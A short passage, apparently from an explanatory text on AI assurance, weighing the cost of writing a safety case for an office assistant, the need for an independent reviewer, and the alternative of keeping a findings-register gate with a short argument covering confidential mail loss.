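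A safety case answers several objections to the gate, because its writer has to explain how the findings interact and why the testing was sufficient. For the fourth candidate, the argument about F5 would depend on employees checking leave figures against the policy page. A sceptical reader could reject that, since people use an assistant so they don't have to look things up.

Writing the argument might take weeks, and it needs revision whenever the model or a tool changes. It also needs an independent reader who knows the system and is willing to reject the argument. Without one, a missing test can be easier to overlook in a fluent argument than in a register, where it appears as an empty row. For an office assistant, the company could limit the work by writing a few pages on the worst outcome, the loss of confidential mail, and keeping the gate for everything else.
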